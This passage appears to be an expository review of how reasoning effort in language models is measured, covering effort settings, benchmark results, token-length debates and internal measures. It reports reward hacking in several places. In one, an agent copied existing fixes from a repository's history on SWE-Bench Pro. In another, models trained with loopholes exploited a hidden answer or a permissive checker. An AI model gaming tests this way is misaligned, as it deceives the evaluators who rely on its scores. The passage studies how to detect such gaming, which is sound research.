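Raising the effort usually raises the average score, with smaller gains towards the top. On the 2025 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, the larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4 percent at low effort, 80.0 at medium and 92.5 at high, according to OpenAI. On a broad test of knowledge, its score rose only from 85.9 to 90.0. *Argo-Bench* gives results for newer models on long data-analysis tasks:

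| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The GPT-6 and Claude models in the same test improved at every step. GPT-6 Astra gained 18.5 points from low to extra-high, so an evaluator who tested it only at low would have missed more than a third of its best score. Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse at high than at medium. Each row covers only the tasks that the model completed at every level, so small differences between rows may reflect different tasks.

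Sun and colleagues tested eight models on four benchmarks. They call reasoning effort a credence good, the economists' term for something whose value a buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair that may have been unnecessary. If a model solves a task at high effort, the user doesn't learn whether low effort would have been enough. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models on the AIME, on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and on 44 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

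| Benchmark and model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| AIME 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPQA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPQA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |
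| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 47.7 | 50.0 |

Sonnet 5 did better on AIME and GPQA at "none" than at "low", probably because the two settings differ in more than effort. For this model, Sun and colleagues produced "none" by switching off the separate thinking stage, which still let the model write out its work in the answer. They apparently did not choose an effort level, and the model's default is high. If so, "none" was high effort without a thinking stage and does not belong at the bottom of the scale.

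The SWE-Bench Pro rows show no clear trend. With 44 tasks and one run of each, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Runs that passed but cost more than $5 were also counted as failures, which penalises the more expensive effort levels.

These rows come from a corrected version of the benchmark. In the original version, an agent could look up the real fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at extra-high, and its score rose from 61.4 to 77.3. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, it scored 59.1 at both levels. Much of the extra effort had apparently gone into finding an existing answer. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a run that copies the fix is poor evidence that the model was trying to repair the software.

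### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model's average score can rise while it fails tasks it solved at a lower effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol gained five TerminalBench tasks and lost eight between high and extra-high effort, going from 76 to 73 out of 89. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest levels. Sun and colleagues do not claim that effort caused these losses. If a model has an even chance of solving a task at both levels, one run at each will show a success at the lower level and a failure at the higher one a quarter of the time. In a further analysis with four runs per level, losses still occurred, but at rates comparable to chance.

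Some of the losses may also come from time limits. On TerminalBench, each model had the same time limit for a task at every effort level, so a model that makes more calls and checks is more likely to run out of time.

Better evidence that the setting helps comes from Sun and colleagues, who used 113 long coding tasks to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed if it got a second attempt after failing at low effort. The estimated success rate was 59.6 percent when the second attempt was also at low effort and 76.8 percent when it was at extra-high. Both policies allow two attempts, so the 17-point difference comes from the higher effort level.

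### Cost by level

To measure what higher effort costs when it isn't needed, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. The number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the model reread the growing conversation on each call, so the cost of reading alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Across all the models and benchmarks, the highest level cost at most 42 times as much as the lowest.

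Turning off reasoning sometimes raised the cost. On tasks it solved at every effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with effort set to "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the "none" runs cost 4.58 times as much. The model did less thinking within each call and made up for it with more steps. An evaluator who counted only reasoning tokens would have concluded that it did the least work at "none".

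### Three causes of one complaint

In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people stayed on the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

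On March 26, Anthropic introduced a change meant to make resuming idle sessions cheaper. After an hour without activity, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. The model's context still included its edits and commands, but no longer the reasoning behind them. Users described the model as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

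On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

The first change affected effort, because the models had as much room to reason as before and anyone could restore the old behaviour by choosing high. The second affected opportunity, because the model lost access to its earlier work and a higher effort setting would not have brought it back. Models in an evaluation can also differ in this access. According to OpenAI, its models before GPT-5.6 do not have access to their reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas the GPT-5.6 models do.

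The brevity instruction is harder to classify as a change in opportunity or effort. It set an advisory budget for visible text, which is a change in opportunity. But a model may use the text between tool calls to plan its next step, and an instruction to be brief might also lead it to check less, which would be a drop in effort. The 3 percent drop in the score is not enough to tell which changed. Comparing the number of checks and the amount of hidden reasoning with and without the instruction would help.

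Users could not have distinguished these causes by the quality of the work alone. The changes affected different models and sessions on different dates, and Anthropic says it did not at first reproduce the problems in internal use or in its evaluations. A record of the effort level, the system prompt and the retained reasoning for each request would have made the three changes much easier to tell apart.

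### Trying or obeying

An evaluator who sets a model to low effort and sees a short answer has learned that the model followed an instruction. The user chooses the effort level, so the level does not measure how hard the model tries, just as the dollar bills in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment did not measure how hard the students tried.

A model that works hastily because its effort setting is low can still be trying. If it fails a task at low effort but reliably succeeds at high effort with the same budget and tools, then it could have put in more effort at the low setting, and its failure there was not due to a lack of ability. Comparing levels this way helps to estimate how much effort a model could put in.

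The comparison is less informative at the top of the scale. Anthropic describes max as having no constraints on token spending, but there is no higher level to test whether the model was holding back. Some models may also follow the setting more closely than others. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 respects effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium. If Opus 4.7 did less work than Opus 4.6 at low effort, it may just have been following the setting more closely.

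When the effort level is fixed, differences between tasks are harder to explain as the model following the effort instruction, because that instruction is the same each time. They reflect how much work the model puts into each problem, which can be poorly matched to how much the problem needs. Sun and colleagues asked models to read a task and choose the lowest effort level that would solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than picking a level at random.

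## Reading the length of the reasoning as a sign of effort

At a fixed effort setting, a model writes much longer reasoning on some problems than on others. Evaluators often use this length, counted in tokens, to measure how hard the model worked. This is reasonable only if length depends on what the problem demands. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens for every question, the count could not be used to measure its effort.

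### The match with human response times

The best evidence that length follows demand comes from a comparison with people. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, set people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond and counted the models' reasoning tokens. They didn't time the models because, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains, processing time depends more on the hardware than on the work a model does. The problems came from seven tasks:

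| Task | What it involves | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Adding and subtracting small numbers | 84 | 60, for both formats |
| Arithmetic in words | The same, with the numbers spelled out | 84 | |
| Syllogisms | Deducing a conclusion from premises | 32 | 24 |
| Logical consistency | Judging whether statements fit together | 20 | 84 |
| Relational reasoning | Working out an order from pairwise comparisons | 84 | 310 |
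| Intuitive reasoning | Judging causes in short everyday stories | 144 | 58 |
| ARC | Inferring the rule that transforms a coloured grid | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

These counts are from two later studies that reuse the material: Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, and, for ARC, Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. (The two Wangs are different people.)

De Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote on each problem with the time people spent on it. Within tasks, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. When they averaged tokens and times over each of the seven tasks, the correlation between the averages was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

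The lower figure matters more to an evaluator, who usually wants to interpret one response to one problem. A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times within a task (0.57² ≈ 0.32). A long response is therefore only modest evidence that people would take a long time to solve the problem.

The correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven points. Part of it may come from the size of the answers, since a person has to fill in an ARC grid cell by cell and a model may write the grid out while it reasons. But ARC can't explain all of it, because Hu and Wang left ARC out, tested two other models and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across tasks.

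### The 2026 exchange

The study drew three critical letters in the same journal, and de Varda and colleagues answered each of them.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the match could arise even if models don't respond to difficulty. Developers train reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer worked solutions. A model may simply have learned which kinds of problem go with long solutions and be reproducing that style.

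Vankov and colleagues tested this on six of the tasks with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. They removed the reasoning in one condition and used low, medium and high effort in others. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks. They would expect more reasoning to raise accuracy and less to lower it if the model solved the tasks through those tokens. They also looked at twelve sums with one-digit and two-digit numbers. People took longer over the two-digit sums, but the model wrote about as many tokens for both.

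Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence when a task is easy. According to Wang, all six reasoning models in the data that de Varda and colleagues released solved every arithmetic problem, so more reasoning could not have improved their accuracy. The condition without reasoning is more informative. If a model does just as well without reasoning, and didn't write its working into the answer instead, then the extra tokens it generates at higher levels are real computation that the problem didn't need. An evaluator can conclude from the token count that the model did more work, but not that the problem was hard.

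According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length increases with known sources of difficulty in arithmetic: subtracting rather than adding, carrying a digit, and having more numbers or longer ones. They said that a long response to a problem as trivial as 2 + 2 reflects what happens at the very bottom of the difficulty scale. Hu and Wang repeated the test on both gpt-oss models at three effort levels, and the harder kind of problem took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was a comparison of one-digit and two-digit numbers, the same contrast in which Vankov and colleagues had seen little difference.

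The 47 out of 48 result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it comes from 16 comparisons made three times. The length of the arithmetic reasoning barely changed between effort levels, so the repeats add little. A sum with three numbers is also longer to read than a sum with two, so a model could be responding to the length of the question. Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 15 looks no longer than 21 + 15. When the numbers were written as digits, carrying slowed people down and led gpt-oss-120b to write significantly more. Across the two models together, the effect was not significant (p ≈ 0.08). So there is some evidence that reasoning length depends on the structure of a sum as well as its appearance, but it comes mainly from the larger model.

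Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which Hu and colleagues trained student models to imitate the written reasoning of a reasoning model. The students still wrote at length, but their average match with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If the match came only from copying the length of worked solutions, imitation should have preserved more of it.

Hu's letter raises a different objection, that the text may not reflect the computation that produces the answer. On this view, the reasoning affects what the model writes next because it becomes part of the model's input, but the written steps need not match the steps the network takes. A researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) goes further and says that a lot of the text isn't useful and can be removed.

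De Varda and colleagues accept much of this. De Varda told MIT News that the reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably doesn't happen in language. They replied to Hu that reasoning doesn't have to be faithful for its length to predict human times. That seems right, because each token takes one more pass through the network whatever the word is, so the count measures computation even if the text describes it poorly. But if an evaluator could delete half the text without changing the answer, the count overstates how much of that computation went into the task.

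Dujmović objects, using the analogy of a bird and a car, that two systems can behave alike without working alike. De Varda and colleagues reply that the match in behaviour still needs explaining, and that they place it at the "rational" level, meaning that it concerns what a problem demands of any system that solves it well. It does not imply that people and models go through the same steps. This objection is the least damaging to an evaluator's use of length, which requires only that length track what the problem demands. However, it does rule out inferring strain from length alone. People who take a long time to respond often feel strain and want to stop, but the correlation doesn't show that anything similar accompanies a long chain of thought.

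### Whether length follows the effort setting

Hu and Wang's main question was whether the match with people changes with the effort setting. They considered three possibilities. Higher effort might bring a model closer to the human pattern, medium effort might come closest, or the setting might make no difference. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on the six tasks other than ARC, and for each model, level and task computed

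$$r = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT),$$

where $C$ is the number of reasoning tokens on a problem and $RT$ is the human response time. They took logarithms because a few very long responses would otherwise dominate the result.

The match was almost the same at every effort level. Within tasks, it averaged 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high, on a scale that makes correlations easier to average. Across tasks, it was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Hu and Wang conclude that a model learns in training how to distribute its reasoning over problems, and that the effort setting doesn't change this.

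Their statistics are less decisive. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if two levels differ, divided by the probability of the data if they don't. The three comparisons gave Bayes factors of 0.41, 0.43 and 0.42, so the data are about 2.4 times as probable if there is no difference. By convention, a Bayes factor between one third and three is inconclusive. Each comparison had only twelve pairs of correlations, one for each combination of model and task.

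A more serious problem is that the setting may not have changed the models' behaviour much. As a manipulation check, Hu and Wang divided the average number of tokens at high effort by the average at low effort. The ratio was about 1.0 on both kinds of arithmetic. Length changed more on logical consistency and relational reasoning, but still little compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang write that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the effort setting failed to change the length. They nevertheless treat the small changes as a finding, concluding that the setting caps how much a model may write and that training determines what it writes below that cap.

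Other evidence about the same models makes this reading doubtful. OpenAI trained them to reason for longer at higher levels, and the larger one did far better on competition mathematics at high effort than at low. A ceiling would shorten only long reasoning, but in *BiasTrace* the setting changed the length of reasoning that was only a few sentences long. The setting can have a far larger effect in other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how the presentation of options affects agents' choices, estimates that GPT-5's reasoning in one condition cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal, and over 100 times as much at medium.

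The setting may not have fully reached the models. In gpt-oss it is a few words in the system prompt, and if the software that runs the model left them out, all three conditions would be the same experiment. Hu and Wang had the models always choose the highest-scoring token, so identical prompts should have produced nearly identical responses, and results much like theirs. However, the changes on the logic and relational tasks suggest that the setting had some effect. The tasks may also have been too easy, since there isn't much working to add for a two-digit sum. The question can't be settled from the published averages, but running the same software on a few competition problems would show whether the levels work there.

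Even an effort setting that worked perfectly might have left the match unchanged. If high effort tripled the length of every response, $\log C$ would rise by $\log 3$ on every problem, and adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation. A constant match therefore can't show that the setting is a ceiling. Length may rank problems about equally well at any effort level, even though counts at low and high effort are not comparable.

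### Long failures

People and models may agree on which problems are hard and still respond to the difficulty differently. Wang distinguishes *difficulty registration*, which means spending more on harder problems than on easier ones, from *deliberation allocation*, which is how an agent distributes further work once it has met a difficulty. For example, two students might both spend longest on the hardest exam questions, but when stuck, one quickly moves on while the other works for half an hour and still gets the question wrong. Their average times could rank the questions in the same order. The correlations in the original study measure registration but provide little information about allocation.

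To measure allocation, Wang reanalysed the released data for six reasoning models on ARC, intuitive reasoning and relational reasoning. The main analysis fits the equation

$$\log t = a_{\text{problem}} + b_{\text{solver}} + (\beta + \Delta m)\,c + \text{error}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of an attempt, in seconds for a person and tokens for a model, and $c$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The indicator $m$ is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The term $a_{\text{problem}}$ accounts for whatever makes a problem long for everyone, and $b_{\text{solver}}$ accounts for the usual length of each model's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ is the difference between people's successful and failed attempts at the same problem, and $\Delta$ is how far the difference for models departs from that.

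On ARC the departure was large, with $\Delta = -0.66$ and a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Wang also fitted people and models separately. Converted from logarithms into percentages, those results are:

| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model attempts, compared with failed ones |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
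| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

On ARC, people who failed a problem spent less time on it than people who solved it, while models that failed wrote more than models that solved it. The pattern was the same on intuitive reasoning. On relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both, but when Wang fitted people and models together on the problems they shared, the direction reversed for models. Each model made only five to eight errors on that task, too few to tell which direction is right.

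Each model answered each problem once, so these figures compare different models on the same problem, and the human figures compare different people. The data don't show that when one model tries the same problem ten times, its failed attempts will be longer than its successful ones.

The human result fits what examiners know about rapid guessing. ARC participants edit a grid, and the software logs each edit. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang controlled for the number of edits, the extra length of successful attempts fell by about half. Some people apparently gave up early, and others worked hard and failed anyway. A short failed attempt is therefore a reasonable but not certain sign that the person didn't try for long.

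The same inference doesn't hold for models. On ARC, longer responses were more likely to be failures. Among responses of similar length, Wang found more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually" in failed ARC attempts, and more repeated phrases in failed relational ones. A model that writes 8,000 tokens has done more computation than one that writes 4,000, but if it spent the second half repeating itself without making progress, it hasn't necessarily put more effort into solving the problem.

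Wang suggests an explanation from the theory of rational decision-making. An agent that has thought for $t$ units should continue as long as the expected improvement from one more unit exceeds its cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}] - V_t > \kappa.$$

$V_t$ is the value of stopping after $t$ units with the best answer so far, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for using another unit. A person who is stuck may expect little from another minute, which also takes effort and is boring. A model may continue because its training favours further search, or because $\kappa$ is small. The simplest recipe for training reasoning models doesn't penalise extra length, so the model has little reason to stop while more reasoning might improve its answer. Training can also encourage length for its own sake if the reward happens to favour features of longer responses. We can't tell from Wang's data which of these explanations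 applies.

Failed responses may also be long for a simpler reason, which is that a model stops once it finds a convincing answer and otherwise keeps looking. The length would then result from the difficulty the model had on that attempt, and a long failed response would be weak evidence that the model gave up too soon. The length still wouldn't show whether the model lacked the ability or kept following the wrong approach.

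An experiment can test whether the extra text helps. The supplement to an earlier version of Wang's paper uses a simulation to show what to look for when an evaluator cuts a successful response short and asks for an answer. If all the reasoning was useful, the model should usually need most of it before it can answer. If a response contains $p$ tokens of padding for every useful token, the answer is available after a fraction $1/(1+p)$ of its length, or halfway through when there is as much padding as useful work. Wang proposes an experiment that gives randomly chosen token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and measures how the chance of a correct answer changes. This would show how much the opportunity to reason longer helps on that problem, but the evaluator would still need to check how much of the budget the model used.

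### Comparing lengths

Length is most useful for comparing runs of one model on one problem, with the prompt, effort setting and budget held fixed. Suppose a model fails a problem after 900 tokens, then succeeds in nine more runs, using between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens each time. The first run may well have failed from too little effort, since the model can reason for longer on this problem and succeeds when it does. If all ten runs fail after about 5,000 tokens, the lengths don't suggest low effort, although the model might still succeed at a higher setting. If the failed runs take 12,000 tokens and the successful ones 5,000, the model was probably still searching for an answer in the failed runs, and telling it to think for longer is unlikely to help.

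The prompt has to stay the same because small changes to it can greatly change the length of the reasoning. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, presenting one option as the default roughly tripled the cost of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, with the effort level unchanged.

Comparisons between problems are riskier, even for one model. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens to square a number than to work out a sum and then square it. The second task includes the first, so it should take at least as much effort. Averages over many problems are safer, as the correlations with human times show, but the relation between length and effort often fails for single problems, so it is weak evidence that a model tried harder on one problem than on another.

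Raw token counts from different models should not be compared, because each developer divides text into tokens in its own way and the same paragraph can have different lengths in two models. Wang avoids comparing models' token counts for this reason. The models may also differ in how much computation a token takes and in what an effort level such as "high" means. With many closed models, the evaluator sees only a summary of the reasoning, written by another model, and the summary's length doesn't indicate the length of the original. Instead, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* uses the number of tokens the developer bills for. That figure includes the final answer, so a model that reasons briefly and then writes a long explanation can appear to have reasoned at length.

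If models must be compared, the length of each model's reasoning can at least be measured against its own usual length. Suppose one model normally writes 1,000 tokens on a set of problems and writes 3,000 on a new one, while another goes from 5,000 to 6,000. The first has tripled its usual length and the second has added a fifth, although the second still wrote twice as many tokens. These ratios correct for differences in how the models divide text into tokens, but they don't show which model tried harder, because the second may already have been close to the most it could usefully do.

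## Measures of effort that look past length

Token counts rise with difficulty to some extent, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b's counts also align with human response times. But a count gives the same weight to a token that completes a proof as to one that repeats the question. Researchers have therefore looked for better measures inside the network, in how early the answer becomes available, and in how the reasoning steps depend on each other.

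Some of these measures track the work a model did, and others track the progress it made. A model can do a lot of work without making progress, like someone walking in circles. Work counts as effort only if it is directed at the task. A good measure of effort should rise when an evaluator gets a model to work harder.

### The deep-thinking ratio

A language model's network is a stack of layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers, and a final step converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer to show what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) use it to find how late each prediction settles. They assume that predictions that settle early took little thinking.

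The procedure has four steps:

1. For each token $t$ in the response and each layer $l$, use the logit lens to get the prediction $p_{t,l}$.
2. Measure its distance from the last layer's prediction $p_{t,L}$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{t,l} = H\!\left(\frac{p_{t,L}+p_{t,l}}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,L}) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_{t,l})$. Here $H$ is entropy, which is higher the more widely a prediction spreads its probability. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical.
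3. Find the settling layer $c_t$, the first layer at which $D_{t,l}$ is at most a threshold $g$.
4. Compute the share of the $T$ tokens that settle in the last part of the stack:

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\,\#\{t : c_t \ge \rho L\}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$, so in a model with 36 layers, a token counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles at layer 31 or later. A prediction that comes close at layer 12 and then moves away again still has a settling layer of 12, so the rule is looser than the word "settles" suggests. In one example response, words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late.

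Chen and colleagues tested both gpt-oss models at three effort levels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each model answered every question 25 times on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond. They sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.687 over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and was positive in 30 of them. The same procedure gave −0.594 for token count and 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence in its own text.

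A measure can correlate strongly with accuracy across five groups of responses but predict little about any single response. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, show this for a similar measure, the average depth at which a model's predictions become confident. When they grouped a small mathematics model's responses by this depth, accuracy rose steadily from 17 percent in the lowest group to 41 percent in the highest. Yet the rank correlation between depth and correctness for individual responses was only about 0.15. At that level, a randomly chosen correct response would have a greater depth than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

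The ratio also falls when the effort setting rises, which is a more serious problem for a measure of effort. On both benchmarks where Chen and colleagues report this comparison, gpt-oss-120b had its highest ratio at low effort and its lowest at high effort, even though it was more accurate at high effort. They suggest that at high effort the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each token needs less revision, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable across models or settings.

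Two responses to the same AIME question illustrate this. Deep-thinking tokens made up 19.0 percent of the 3,725 tokens in the correct response and 13.9 percent of the 27,724 tokens in the wrong one, or about 710 and 3,850 tokens respectively. Measured by the number of deep-thinking tokens, the model worked more than five times as hard on the wrong response, which ended with the model writing that time was short and that it would output a placeholder.

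It is also doubtful that late settling shows work at all. A standard network runs every token through every layer, so a token that settles at layer 35 takes no more arithmetic than one that settles at layer 5. Another known problem is that the logit lens may make a prediction look unsettled when it isn't, because middle layers may hold information in a form that the final step isn't built to read, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that rare tokens settle later than common ones in every model it tested, even with a corrected version of the lens. A response full of unusual symbols could therefore have a high ratio for reasons unrelated to thinking.

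If late settling reflects effort, models should use more of their layers on harder problems. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth of processing did not change with the complexity of the input. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues retested this with a cleaner task in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). The model reads a chain of two to ten family relations and gives a single-token answer naming the relation between two people. In some of the larger models, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones, but most smaller models showed no such difference. The evidence that models used more layers on harder problems was clearer in those the researchers had trained further on the task.

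The ratio does have a practical use. Chen and colleagues drew 48 responses to each question, kept the half with the highest ratios over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, this scored 94.7 percent with half the compute of a vote among all 48, which scored 92.7 percent. The gain is less than one question in 30. Computing the ratio from the first 50 tokens worked as well as using the whole response. But a model has barely started on a competition problem after 50 tokens, so the ratio was probably measuring something other than the work that followed.

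Computing the ratio requires the network's internal numbers, so in practice only the developer's own staff can do it unless the model's weights are open. The calculation doesn't take the task into account, so a model pursuing some other aim could have just as high a ratio.

### Multiple token divergence

Some models come with a small extra network that guesses the next prediction cheaply, usually to speed up writing. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Token Divergence*, use it as a yardstick. At each step, the main network runs the newest token through all its layers. The extra network receives the newest token and the main network's finished state from the token before, and runs them through as little as one layer. If the two make the same prediction, the deeper layers added nothing that a shortcut couldn't supply. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between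 the full prediction $\pi$ and the shortcut's prediction $\pi_s$, averaged over the response:

$$\text{MTD}_t = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_s(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the full model gives the first a 90 percent chance. If the shortcut also gives it 90 percent, the divergence is 0. If the shortcut gives it 1 percent, the divergence is about 3.8.

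The main tests used MiMo-7B, which has a built-in extra network, and mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Divergence rose only weakly with difficulty. For MiMo-7B's own solutions, the correlation was 0.20 after controlling for the probability the model assigned to its own text. For Mistral 7B, another small model, it was about 0.05.

Herrmann and colleagues also paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, and the one with the lower divergence was correct 67 percent of the time. So more accurate reasoning goes with lower values of this measure and higher values of the deep-thinking ratio, though both are supposed to increase with effort. *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction* (2025), an earlier paper from the same line of work, introduced a score for how much new information each token adds to a model's internal state.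 With a small Llama model, correct answers had higher scores, the opposite of the divergence result.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some models tend to oversimplify their reasoning and others to overcomplicate it, so extra computation helps the first kind but is a bad sign in the second. The models and tasks do differ. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models on competition problems, while MiMo-7B and Mistral 7B wrote shorter solutions to easier problems. The two measures can also disagree about the same token. The extra network starts from the finished state of the previous token, which may already contain the next step. If so, the extra network predicts that step easily and the divergence is low, even if the main network's prediction settles late.

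Both results may partly reflect confidence. When a model is unsure how to continue, a second network is more likely to disagree with it. In *Probability is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty in mathematical reasoning by counting the tokens at which two models strongly disagreed, and accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose. Confidence could also raise the deep-thinking ratio. A confident final prediction puts nearly all its probability on one token, while the middle layers' predictions are more spread out, so the prediction tends to settle late. A less confident final prediction may resemble a middle layer's prediction much sooner. On this account, confident responses have high ratios and low divergence, and they are more often right.

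Confidence probably explains only part of the link between divergence and accuracy. In the paired solutions, choosing the one to which the model assigned the higher probability was right 73 percent of the time, which is better than choosing by divergence. When the two criteria agreed, the choice was right 80 percent of the time, so divergence seems to add some information. Comparing responses of equal confidence would show how much of each measure's link with accuracy is independent of confidence.

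Neither sign shows whether these measures track effort, because a model can work hard and fail. A better test would raise a model's effort setting and check whether the measure rises too. The deep-thinking ratio fails that test on gpt-oss-120b, and Herrmann and colleagues compared tasks and levels of difficulty rather than effort settings.

Measuring divergence requires the model's full output probabilities and a suitable extra network. Training one for Mistral 7B took about ten hours on a consumer graphics card. The network's size matters because the divergence falls close to zero if the network is too good a shortcut, and adds little to the token probabilities if it is too weak. Divergence reflects work more than progress, since it can be high while the model works out a useless step, and it has no link to trying.

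### Truncation tests

A third approach tests how much of its reasoning a model needs before it can answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets its training reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less effort than solving the problem, so a model that exploits one should be able to give its answer after very little of its reasoning, however long and sensible the full text looks.

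The test works as follows:

1. Let the model write its full reasoning.
2. Cut the text at several percentages of its length.
3. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
4. Sample several answers (five for mathematics) and record the share that earn the reward.
5. Plot that share against the percentage of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

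Suppose the shares at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the reasoning are 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The area is about 0.28. If the shares are instead 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the area is about 0.98, and most of the reasoning made no difference to the answer.

Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems with a loophole. In one version, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the automatic checker accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. As a model began to exploit a loophole, its area rose sharply, while it stayed flat for a model trained without loopholes. Reasoning length changed similarly in both, so a token count would not have revealed the difference.

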